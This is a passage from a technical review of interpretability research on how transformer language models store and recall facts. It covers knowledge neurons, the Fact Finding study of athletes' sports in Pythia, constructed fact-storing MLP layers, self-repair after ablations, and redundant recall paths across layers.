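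Some of these neurons may respond mainly to the relation. Two facts with the same relation shared more than a quarter of their neurons. Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that recurred most often among facts about places of birth and set their value vectors to zero. BERT's perplexity on those facts, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers, roughly doubled from 1,450 to 2,996. On other relations it rose by only 1.1%. To edit a single fact, they first had to discard neurons shared by many facts with the same relation. They then changed the remaining value vectors to favour a new answer, which became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same change to random neurons never succeeded.

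Another reason for doubt is that these neurons could help put "Dublin" into the output after other parts of the network have looked it up. Dai and colleagues examined only neurons at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, and most of the ones they found were in the top layers.

### The same method finds neurons for grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to grammar, using pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the method picked out one neuron in layer 9 for every pair with "these" or "those". For singular nouns, it picked out a neuron in layer 10 for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". By several measures, grammar was about as localized as facts, and in the same top layers.

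Setting the plural neuron to zero made "two", "both" and "several" less probable before plural nouns, although the search for the neuron had used none of these words. It also made "scattered" less probable. "Scattered rioting" is grammatical, but "scattered" occurs more often with plurals, so the neuron seems to track word co-occurrence more than a grammatical rule.

The interventions also rarely changed which word the model chose. In the largest change that Niu and colleagues report, the share of pairs in which BERT preferred the grammatical word fell from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Some of their evidence comes from edits made with ROME. After one edit made GPT-2 XL recommend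 a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

This critique contains two objections. The first, which the numbers support well, is that the chosen neurons have too little influence to be where the model stores a fact. The second is that what the neurons store is too closely tied to particular words to count as knowledge. This could be true even if each pattern had its own neuron, so it bears much more on what the stored items are than on whether they are separate. The grammar neurons don't count against localized facts either, since a network could have some neurons for plurals and others for capital cities. They do show that the method readily produces a short list of neurons, which is unsurprising when the researcher adjusts a threshold until the list is short.

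Other researchers kept using knowledge neurons as a tool. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, used them to strengthen or suppress recall while models answered reasoning questions, which improved or worsened the models' reasoning. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extended the search to facts about images. These uses require only that the neurons influence recall, which Niu and colleagues don't deny.

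### Reducing a lookup to five layers

Researchers found knowledge neurons by searching for influential units, but the search did not explain how those units compute an answer. In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a trained model gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport.

The Google DeepMind team chose athletes because "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so the model must usually combine the two tokens before it can identify anyone. They expected this to involve superposition. The model had to name each athlete's sport, and with only three possible answers (baseball, basketball and American football), the task provides hundreds of examples of each. They used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task for a large number of athletes. From a bigger list,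 they kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They point out that such a filter can include athletes whose sport the model guessed by luck. If the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it didn't know, about 333 guesses would be right. The 50% threshold makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

They then removed as much of the model as they could without losing the answer. One attention head in layer 16 was especially important for carrying the sport from the name to the end of the prompt. From that head's weights and the model's output weights, they calculated one vector for each sport. The predicted sport is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the residual stream at the end of the name, after adding a constant for each sport. The sport is *linearly readable* when a simple rule like this works. The rule came from the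 model's weights, so it could not have learned the athletes' sports from examples, as a trained probe might.

With this rule they could stop the model at any layer and read off its answer. They found that the words before the name hardly mattered, and neither did attention from layer 2 onwards (counting from 0). For two-token names, they could also replace everything before layer 2 with a sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname.

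| What remains of the model | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100%, because of the filter |
| Layers 0–15, then the reading rule | 98% |
| Layers 0–6, then the reading rule | about 90% |
| Layers 0–6 without the earlier words or attention from layer 2 | 85% |
| MLP layers 2–6 only, with the sum of two name vectors as input (two-token names) | 86% |

A classifier trained on the sum of the name vectors alone was about 50% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. The five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, therefore do most of the lookup. This is strong evidence that a *class* of facts has a location. The team then tested two hypotheses about how individual facts are arranged within those layers.

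### Does each neuron recognize whole names?

A single neuron can detect one full name, like the hand-built neuron for Angela Merkel, but the layers would soon run out of neurons if each athlete needed a separate one. Instead, each neuron could respond to several athletes, and each athlete could activate several neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but if every neuron covered a different set of athletes, such errors would mostly cancel out while the neurons' contributions to the correct sport added up. The Google DeepMind team called this hypothesis single-step detokenization because each neuron would convert the tokens directly into facts about the person.

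If so, the five layers should work in parallel, without depending on one another's output. The team tested this by replacing the signal from one MLP layer to another with its average. Performance fell significantly, especially when they replaced signals from layer 2. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, because layer 2 might change every name in the same way and later layers might depend on that change.

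The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact the model can recall about one person, since recognizing "Michael Jordan" is the same task whatever the question. The team took nine facts about Jordan that the model could recall. One neuron at a time, they replaced each neuron's activation in the five layers with its average over all athletes and measured the effect on each fact. For almost every pair of facts, the correlation between the two sets of effects was very low. The exception was the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both are years.

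This result covers only one athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one changes. Still, it suggests that although all facts about a subject have nearly the same key in ROME, different facts can depend on different neurons within that pattern of activations.

The team's last test of this hypothesis asked which neurons do the combining. They measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its responses to the separate parts would predict:

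excess = (both names) − (first name only) − (surname only) + (neither)

"First name only" is the average over names such as Michael Smith, and "surname only" is the average over names such as Keith Jordan. Three idealized neurons show how it works.

| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Jordan | Keith Smith | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the two names | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
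| Requires both names | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Requires either name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If neurons detected names in a single step, the excess should arise inside the neurons that directly affect the sport, when they apply their activation function. For the median athlete, only about 23% of it arose there. The rest was already present in those neurons' inputs, so earlier layers had begun to combine the names. The Google DeepMind team warns that this measure involved many subjective choices, but all three tests are evidence against the hypothesis.

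### Do early layers build a code for each name?

A sum of name vectors is an awkward input for a lookup. Suppose a neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the sum and activates above some threshold. The vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan add up to the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan:

(Michael + Jordan) + (Tim + Duncan) = (Michael + Duncan) + (Tim + Jordan)

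So the dot products must also have the same total. If both real athletes' names push the neuron above its threshold, at least one of the swapped names must too.

Under the *hash and lookup* hypothesis, early layers solve this problem by turning each name into a code that is nearly perpendicular to the codes for other names, even those that share a token. Later layers match each code to a sport. Only the later layers would hold knowledge about athletes, because the early ones would scramble any pair of names in the same way.

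The strict version failed two tests. A probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, though with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. If early layers only scrambled names, the probe should have found no trace of the sport there, and its accuracy should then have jumped. MLP outputs were also larger for famous names than for made-up ones, whereas early layers that only scrambled names should treat both alike.

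A third test supported the general idea. The researchers averaged a layer's outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then for the swapped names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the layer preserved the sum, the two averages would be identical. If it completely destroyed the sum, they would be as far apart as if any two unknown names had replaced the swapped ones. The MLP outputs were 60–70% of the way from the first case to the second. With the layers' weights shuffled, the figure was only 20–40%, so the effect comes partly from training, not just from the layers' nonlinearity.

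The team therefore favours a partial version, in which early layers mostly build codes but also add some information about the sport. They admit that this version is extremely hard to falsify. In one experiment, they removed the part of each athlete's vector that lay in the span of the other athletes' vectors. The remainder still identified baseball players slightly better than chance, which seemed to show that the later lookup used information specific to each person. They then realized that if the vectors are noisy, a shared "plays baseball" direction could partly survive the removal, so the result didn't distinguish between the two explanations.

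They did find one neuron with an understandable role. This neuron, in layer 5, was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It partly amplified information that earlier layers had already supplied, but it still separated the athletes fairly well (83%) after the team removed the directions associated with that amplification. It also responded to apparently unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", so although it is important for hundreds of facts, it isn't dedicated to any one of them.

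### Memorization without intermediate steps

The Google DeepMind team judged that they had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal". In a later post they asked whether the goal was achievable at all.

In most tasks, a network can use general properties of its input. An image classifier can detect edges, which help it with pictures it has never seen, and a researcher may find the neurons that detect them. The Google DeepMind team calls such properties macrofeatures. A microfeature, such as being LeBron James, applies to a single example or a few closely related ones. The team defines pure memorization as a task in which knowing some answers doesn't help with the others. For example, knowing James's team is little help in working out which team another player belongs to.

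They argue that no useful macrofeature is available in pure memorization, because if a macrofeature in the input helped predict the answer, the network could generalize. The network's intermediate states can represent irrelevant macrofeatures, such as having the first name George, or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might have an activation of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on through the list. One can describe each neuron as a table of its activations for every name, and the network's output as the sum of these tables. This description is always exact, but it only restates what the network does for each name.

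The sports task isn't quite pure memorisation, as the team acknowledges. Some surnames reveal the sport, and a name's cultural origin may offer a hint. They call such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb", and expect meaningful intermediate steps only for the rules. They also mention other kinds of explanation: the neurons might act as many weak, unrelated predictors whose outputs add up, or one might explain an answer by the training examples that produced it. But each failed hypothesis has many close variants, and they saw no efficient way to search through them all.

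The argument seems sound, but it concerns *meaningful steps*, and a network can store facts separately without having any. An ordinary lookup table, for example, has no internal structure to discover, but you can delete one row without changing the others. If Pythia's five layers resembled such a table, researchers would find no intermediate concepts in them, yet the facts would still be separate enough to satisfy Ramsey and his coauthors. So the failure to explain the lookup is not evidence that its facts are inseparable.

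The study ruled out the strict forms of two simple accounts, but it looked mainly at neurons and whole layers, so it did not test every way of dividing the layers. Dividing the *weights* into directions might work better. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, reports that memorized content tends to lie in directions of weight space where a small change affects very few examples. This separates memorized content as a class from shared skills, but it does not separate individual facts from each other.

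### Layers built to store chosen facts

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculated weights that make an MLP layer store any list of facts they chose, rather than analyzing a trained layer. Each subject has a key vector and each possible answer has a value vector. The layer stores a fact if its output for the subject's key has a larger dot product with the right value vector than with any other. The output doesn't have to equal the right value vector, so the layer needs far fewer weights than it otherwise would.

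The construction has three steps:

1. Give every answer a short code by multiplying a vector for it by a random matrix. A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss implies that the length of the code need only grow with the logarithm of the number of answers, unless the answers' vectors are very tightly packed.
2. For each number in the code, build a group of neurons that outputs the right number for every key.
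3. Expand the code back into a full-sized vector that picks out the right answer.

The second step does the memorizing. In the simplest case, each key has a single 1 and a single −1, with zeros elsewhere. With three dimensions there are six such keys, and three neurons can handle all of them. Neuron 1 is on only if the key's first entry is 1, neuron 2 only if the second is, and so on. Suppose the key (1, −1, 0) should give 5 and the key (1, 0, −1) should give 8. Both turn on neuron 1 alone, so we give that neuron the weights (0, −5, −8):

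- For (1, −1, 0), the output is 0 × 1 + (−5) × (−1) + (−8) × 0 = 5.
- For (1, 0, −1), the output is 0 × 1 + (−5) × 0 + (−8) × (−1) = 8.

One neuron returns two unrelated numbers, each from its own weight. With 100 dimensions, 100 neurons could return 9,900 numbers, one for each key. The associations share neurons, but someone could still change one association by changing a single weight in each group.

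Keys in real models don't have this simple form. In the general case, Dugan and colleagues randomly choose the weights that determine how strongly each key activates each neuron. The other weights are then the unknowns in a system of linear equations, with one equation per fact. For almost any set of keys, the system has a solution if there are at least as many unknowns as facts. Typically every unknown appears in every equation, so no neuron or weight is used for only one fact.

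The facts are still separable in one sense. The equations have a solution for *any* list of answers, so we can change one answer and solve them again. Doing so may change every weight in the group, but the output for every other key stays exactly the same. This follows from the algebra, and Dugan and colleagues don't report an experiment that shows it. It holds only for the exact keys. In a transformer, attention delivers slightly different versions of a key in different contexts, and the outputs for those could change.

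Storage efficiency is also a reason to expect large models to share neurons among facts. In a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, a neuron has at least 2,000 weights, counting its input and output vectors, but picking one answer out of a million takes only about 20 yes-or-no choices. Giving every fact its own neuron would therefore waste most of the weights, whereas the construction comes within a constant factor of the minimum number of weights theoretically needed when the answers' vectors are well spread out. Dugan and colleagues cite several studies which found that trained language models also store facts at close to the best possible rate. Models are thus unlikely to use a separate neuron for every fact, though they could still devote neurons to a few very common subjects.

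MLP layers trained on the same lists needed only about a twentieth as many weights as the constructed layers, so trained layers must store the facts in a different, more compact way. Dugan and colleagues also had to simplify the transformer before it would use the constructed layers. They explain in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that they removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the MLP, and fixed some of the attention weights so that attention couldn't store the facts instead.

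Researchers took a simplified one-layer transformer that had learned sentences about books and their authors, and replaced its whole MLP with another trained MLP that stored different facts. The transformer then gave the new answers over 99% of the time, and its loss on other words rose by less than about 3%. Knowledge of authors in this transformer was therefore almost completely separable from the rest of the model's language ability, but replacing the whole MLP doesn't test whether knowledge of one author is separable from knowledge of another.

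### One term for every fact

A simpler construction shows how a fact can use every neuron and still be a distinct part of the weights. In Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, the weights into the neurons are random, and the output matrix is a sum with one term per fact:

W_out = v₁ φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂ φ(k₂)ᵀ + v₃ φ(k₃)ᵀ + …

Here φ(k) is the list of neuron activations that key k produces, and v is the value vector of its answer. This is the same scheme as the four-weight layer in the discussion of Ramsey, with a nonlinear step in front. That step makes the overlap between two activation patterns roughly the square of the overlap between their keys. If two keys of length 1 overlap by 0.1, their patterns overlap by only about 0.01. Subtracting one term therefore removes that fact's contribution and changes the output for other keys only slightly.

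The terms still interfere with one another. Garcia and colleagues divide the gap between the right answer and a wrong one into a signal, which comes from the fact's own term, and cross-talk, which comes from all the others. For randomly spread keys and values, the cross-talk grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of facts to weights. The layer works as long as the signal is larger than the cross-talk. In a transformer, it must be larger by some margin, because attention adds noise to the keys.

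They also proved that a *trained* layer has a decomposition of this kind. Given any set of inputs whose activation patterns span the space of neuron activations, the layer can be written exactly as a sum with one term for each input. Each term is the layer's output for that input, weighted by how closely the current activation pattern matches that input's pattern, after a correction for the directions most common among the patterns. In this sense a decomposition always exists, even for the five layers that the Google DeepMind team could not explain.

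However, the theorem holds even for a set of made-up names, so having such a decomposition doesn't make the terms the model's own stored items. Several terms can also contribute to the output for a single input. By the theorem's algebra, if a layer has m neurons and the set has F inputs, an input's own term has an average weight of m/F in its output. With 10,000 neurons and 50,000 facts, that average is one fifth, and the other terms supply the rest. With as many facts as neurons, the average is 1 and the terms don't interfere on those inputs.

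Deleting a term is a rank-one change to W_out. How much it damages other facts depends on the same kind of overlap that Hu and colleagues found to be mostly close to zero in real models. Deleting one fact's term from a crowded layer would therefore usually do little harm to any other single fact. But it might also leave much of the original answer in place, because other terms and other layers still contribute to it.

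## Intervention studies of redundant recall routes

Researchers can test how much of an answer the rest of a model can supply by removing one part during a run and checking how the answer changes. The results are hard to interpret because later parts of the network change their output when an earlier part is missing.

### Self-repair after removing an attention layer

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 CounterFact prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance at the last token in two ways:

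- The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the raw score (the logit) of the model's answer.
- The total effect is the change in that score when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and let all later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement also removes information that later layers may use. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

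Several late MLP layers also responded. In the intact model, they lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the attention layer that had raised it was removed. The attention and MLP responses were strongest at middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. The size of the response followed the size of the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. But almost all of the response at that layer came from MLP layers lowering the score less, and very little came from other attention layers raising it instead.

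Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so would favor networks with spare components. This model was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues guess that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would have a similar effect.

All of this happened at the last token, where the model assembles its answer. It shows that a model has more than one way to deliver "baseball" to the output, but the model could do so without a second copy of the fact about Honus Wagner.

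### Why an answer can survive a removal

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of a narrow set of prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, the model did better without the head.

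Some self-repair happens without another component taking over from the removed head. Just before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves every other contribution slightly larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. Some self-repair also comes from neurons that had been cancelling part of the head's output and stop when the head is removed.

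Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, and one head contributes 1 of those points. The made-up numbers below show three ways that removing the head could lower the score by only 0.3.

| What happens after the removal | Everything else, before | Everything else, after |
|---|---|---|
| Another head contributes 0.7 more | 14 | 14.7 |
| A neuron stops subtracting 0.7 | 14 | 14.7 |
| Rescaling enlarges everything by 5% | 14 | 14 × 1.05 = 14.7 |

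Only the other head is a backup. If a neuron had been subtracting 0.7, the head's net contribution was at most 0.3, so removing the head measured that contribution correctly and the direct effect overstated it. Rescaling is a side effect of the arithmetic. A small loss therefore proves neither that the head was unimportant nor that the model has a backup.

Only a few neurons do the cancelling. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final MLP layer often made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, the neurons changed from prompt to prompt, and none was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

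Rushing and Nanda warn that removing a component can create activations that no real input would produce, so some self-repair may be a by-product of the experiment. They speculate that the rest occurs because each layer reduces whatever error remains in the prediction so far, and several heads can make the same correction. The earliest of these heads normally makes it, but when that head is missing, the error remains and a later head corrects it. In support, they found that feeding some heads' own output back into them reduced those heads' contribution. But some heads that do very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have substitutes.

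Cancellation is also common in unmodified models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer's output partly opposed the previous layer's through much of the network, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 is perpendicular and −1 is exactly opposite). Changing the strength of one layer's output also changed how strongly the next layer opposed it. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, the family behind much of the early evidence for localized facts. The idea that layers steadily add information about a subject may therefore describe older models better than newer ones.

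### Mechanisms whose outputs add up

An answer may also survive a removal because several mechanisms were supporting it all along. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found four such mechanisms, mainly in Pythia 2.8B:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and extract its attributes, largely regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball".
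- Relation heads attend to the words for the relation and raise many answers of the right type, such as the names of countries. Their output hardly depends on the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers at the last token raise many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

They sorted heads by measuring how much of each head's contribution to the right answer came from each part of the prompt. They classified a head as a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution came from the subject as from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse was true.

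One of their prompts was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The scores in this table are invented to show how the mechanisms combine.

| Mechanism | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 6.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

The subject heads support Italy and Rome about equally, and the relation heads support Italy and Spain about equally, but the sum clearly favours Italy. If these were the only possible answers, "Italy" would have a probability of 93%. Without the subject heads, it would still have 68%, even if no other component changed its output. Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive only if the mechanisms also differ in which answers they raise, so two copies of the same mechanism would not count.

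In this example, relation heads and MLP layers supply 2.5 of the 6.5 points for "Italy", but nothing in their output is specific to the Colosseum, so they help the model answer without storing where the building is. This is one reason the choice of measure mattered so much in causal tracing. The probability of "Italy" depends on all four mechanisms, whereas only the subject and mixed heads raise the score of "Italy" above "Spain".

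Chughtai and colleagues drew their evidence for this division of labour from a small, handwritten set of facts, and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. They saw similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

They also think their account partly explains why training a model on "A is B" often doesn't teach it "B is A". This training strengthens the lookup from A and the heads that extract B, but it doesn't strengthen a lookup that starts from B. That would fit the one-way edits Meng and colleagues saw with the Space Needle.

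Niwa and colleagues tested whether two recall routes contribute separately or serve as backups for each other, using prompts whose answer depends on the year. They let the model use the year only through the subject's vector, only through the final position, or through both. In three of the four models, the sum of the gains from the separate routes was within 5% of the gain from both together. In the fourth, it was 7% lower. The route through the subject supplied 64–75% of the total for questions about offices that people held, but 20–46% for questions about teams that athletes played for.

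They then disabled the route through the subject. After they corrected for a measurement artifact, the direct route's contribution had not changed detectably in any model. Before the correction, it appeared to rise by 0.17 to 0.30 of the score difference between the two years' answers, which they might have reported as self-repair. But the measure rose by the same amount when they sent no signal along the direct route, so disabling the subject route had itself raised the measure.

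### How many layers must process the subject?

These experiments mostly concern how an answer reaches the end of the prompt. Hochman and colleagues looked at an earlier stage, in which layers process the subject's tokens. For each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they took 2,000 CounterFact prompts with one-token answers that the model got right, and searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject.

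*Lock*, one of the method's two operations, copies the subject's vectors at one layer into all higher layers, which prevents further processing of the subject. If the model still answers "German" to the Merkel prompt, the vectors at that layer were already good enough to produce the answer.

*Isolate* tests a proposed set of layers, such as 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives the subject's vectors as they were before the first layer, and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. Every other layer below 8 receives vectors from a second prompt, in which Bill Gates replaces Angela Merkel. If the model needs those other layers, it should fail, perhaps by answering "English". If it still answers "German", it does not need them.

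The search for a path then works as follows:

1. Lock the subject's vectors at each layer in turn to find the earliest one that preserves the answer. In the Merkel example, this is layer 9.
2. Feed the starting vectors into the highest layer for which isolate still gives "German". A jump to layer 5 fails, but a jump to layer 4 works.
3. From the output of layer 4, find the next longest jump that works, which leads to layer 8.
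4. Repeat until locking the latest layer on the path preserves the answer, or until the path reaches the layer found in the first step.

The search is greedy, meaning it always takes the longest possible jump and never goes back to try another. To look for an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues reran the search but let the path end at any layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
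| Average last layer of the main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The path lengths count the starting vectors as a step, so the average main path contains 4.9 layers in Llama and 7.0 in Qwen. If layer numbering starts at zero, the average Llama path ends at layer 4.61 and so has 5.6 layers available, while the average Qwen path has 9.0.

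The word "non-contiguous" in the study's title fits recall in Qwen much better than in Llama, since two thirds of Llama's paths skip no layers. For those facts, the study found only that the model needs all of its first few layers. Hochman and colleagues also counted a run as successful whenever the model's top word was right, so a layer that the model can skip by this standard might still make the answer more probable in an ordinary run.

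The vector at the end of a path was necessary but often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues completed the main path and then replaced the subject's vectors in all higher layers, the model failed in over 99% of cases. When they instead supplied only the final vector to the higher layers, it failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.05% in Qwen. Later tokens evidently also use information from earlier steps of the path. In half of Llama's main paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information about the subject to later tokens along the way.

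### Alternative and hybrid paths

An alternative path could share layers with the main one, as long as the two weren't identical. But on average, the alternative paths ended nine or ten layers deeper and made much longer jumps, which suggests they were more than small variations.

Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of a main path to the end of the alternative path for the same fact. For 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, at least one such hybrid worked. Sometimes it took several layers on one path to do what a single layer did on the other.

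These numbers probably understate how many paths exist, because a greedy search misses many combinations. The paths it finds also depend partly on the method. As a check, Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the latest vector from the path itself instead of vectors for another person. The path lengths barely changed, but the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. With no conflicting information to override, the search could jump further before it had to compute the answer.

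The model may never use these alternative paths in an ordinary run. The main path has usually finished by the time the deeper layers receive the subject's vectors, and Hochman and colleagues say that the alternative paths may be remnants of training. They have shown that an intervention can get the right answer out of those layers, but not that the layers normally help to produce it.

Researchers have found the same difficulty with circuits, which are sets of components and connections that can perform a task by themselves. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences about John and Mary with the right name. They found two that were both 100% accurate, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289, but the two shared only 96. They argue that such circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backups that only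 start working after damage.

Their own results are a problem for this reading. When they removed the smaller circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though over 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. Either the few shared connections were crucial, or the rest of the model interfered with the other circuit. In both cases, the model did not have a working spare. Each circuit was sufficient when every connection outside it was cut, but that is a very unusual condition for a network.

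*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searches in Pythia models can return circuits that look different but are interchangeable samples of the same mechanism. Two paths through different layers may likewise be less independent than they appear. Not every ability has an obvious backup, either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models used to distinguish animate from inanimate things, then repeated the search and found almost nothing, though the second search could have missed a larger, less compact backup.

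The kind of redundancy therefore matters. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) distinguishes several features that carry the same content, several pathways within one circuit, and several circuits for one task. The heads that Chughtai and colleagues describe fit the second kind. The alternative paths in Llama and Qwen could be separate circuits or different pathways within the same one.

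### Distributed processing and distributed storage

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge "in a distributed way across multiple layers", but their experiments show directly that several layers must process the subject. By their own account, a layer on a path can extract part of the answer from its weights, transform the subject's vector so that another layer can extract it, or turn an extracted value into a form that the rest of the model can use. Only the first of these requires the layer to store any of the fact.

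Suppose layer 1 combines "Angela" and "Merkel", a single neuron in layer 3 responds to the combination by writing "speaks German", and layer 5 converts this into a form that later attention heads can use. The search would find all three layers necessary, even though one neuron stored the fact. Conversely, a path with a single layer could depend on thousands of neurons in that layer. The length of a path is therefore weak evidence of how widely the fact is spread through the model's weights.

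Some results suggest that path layers do more than store facts. About 15% of all paths needed to pass correct information about the subject to later tokens as early as layer 0. This surprised Hochman and colleagues, who did not expect the model to have found the answer by then. A simple explanation would be that layer 0 passes on the subject's name and later layers look up the fact at another token. If so, the model needs layer 0 to recall the fact but doesn't store the fact there.

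They also looked for signs that the layers first identify the subject. They inserted vectors from each path into a separate prompt designed to make the model output the subject's full name. This produced the name at some point along only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. Either the models can often produce the answer without first forming a vector that identifies the subject, or they form one that this method can't decode.

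Different relations also tended to use different layers. In some cases, the model needed fewer layers to find a place's continent than an organization's headquarters, but the order varied between models. If the layers only assembled names, the relation should make no difference. But questions about continents and headquarters also have different kinds of subjects, so the names could still explain the difference. A better test would compare several facts about the same person. If the model needs a layer for everything it recalls about Merkel, that layer is probably processing her name, whereas a layer it needs for her mother tongue but not for the office she held is a better candidate for storing part of the fact about her mother tongue.

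Alternative paths are more relevant to storage than the length of the main path is. If the model can answer "German" without using a layer's weights on anything to do with Merkel, those weights can't be the only source of the answer. Isolate does not quite show that the model can do this, because it replaces vectors only at the subject's tokens. The skipped layers still process all later tokens, and most alternative paths (80.6% in Llama) pass information about the subject to those tokens. A skipped layer could therefore still look up the fact at the word "is". Only layers below the start of the path receive no information about Merkel.

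Even two fully separate sources might not hold copies of the same fact. One might store Merkel's mother tongue, while the other infers it from her name or the country she governed. CounterFact measures only whether the answer is right, so both would count as recall of the same triple.

### Recall components during training

A model with several possible routes to an answer could switch routes during training without changing the answer. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed 160 facts through 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, and compared the snapshots with the finished model. For each token, they traced back from the output and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They classified these components by what they contributed to: text in general, names and other entities, the answers for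 one relation, or only the answer for a particular fact.

The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, and the number specific to a single answer rose from 11 to 99. The single-answer heads changed the most, with a 48% chance of keeping their role from one snapshot to the next and a 29% chance of becoming inactive, while general heads had a 95% chance of keeping theirs. Meanwhile, the model had learned most of the facts fairly early, reaching 80% accuracy on questions about places by the fifth snapshot and on questions about people's names by the fourteenth.

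Hakimi and colleagues also measured the overlap between two sets of heads, which is the number of heads they share divided by the number in at least one of them. For answer-specific heads, the overlap between the finished model and the snapshot just before it was only 0.2. That snapshot comes from step 200,000 and training ran to about step 652,000, so the comparison spans more than two thirds of training. The changes between earlier snapshots, which were only 5,000 steps apart, are better evidence of rapid turnover. Even there, a head whose contribution is close to the threshold can lose and regain its role without changing much.

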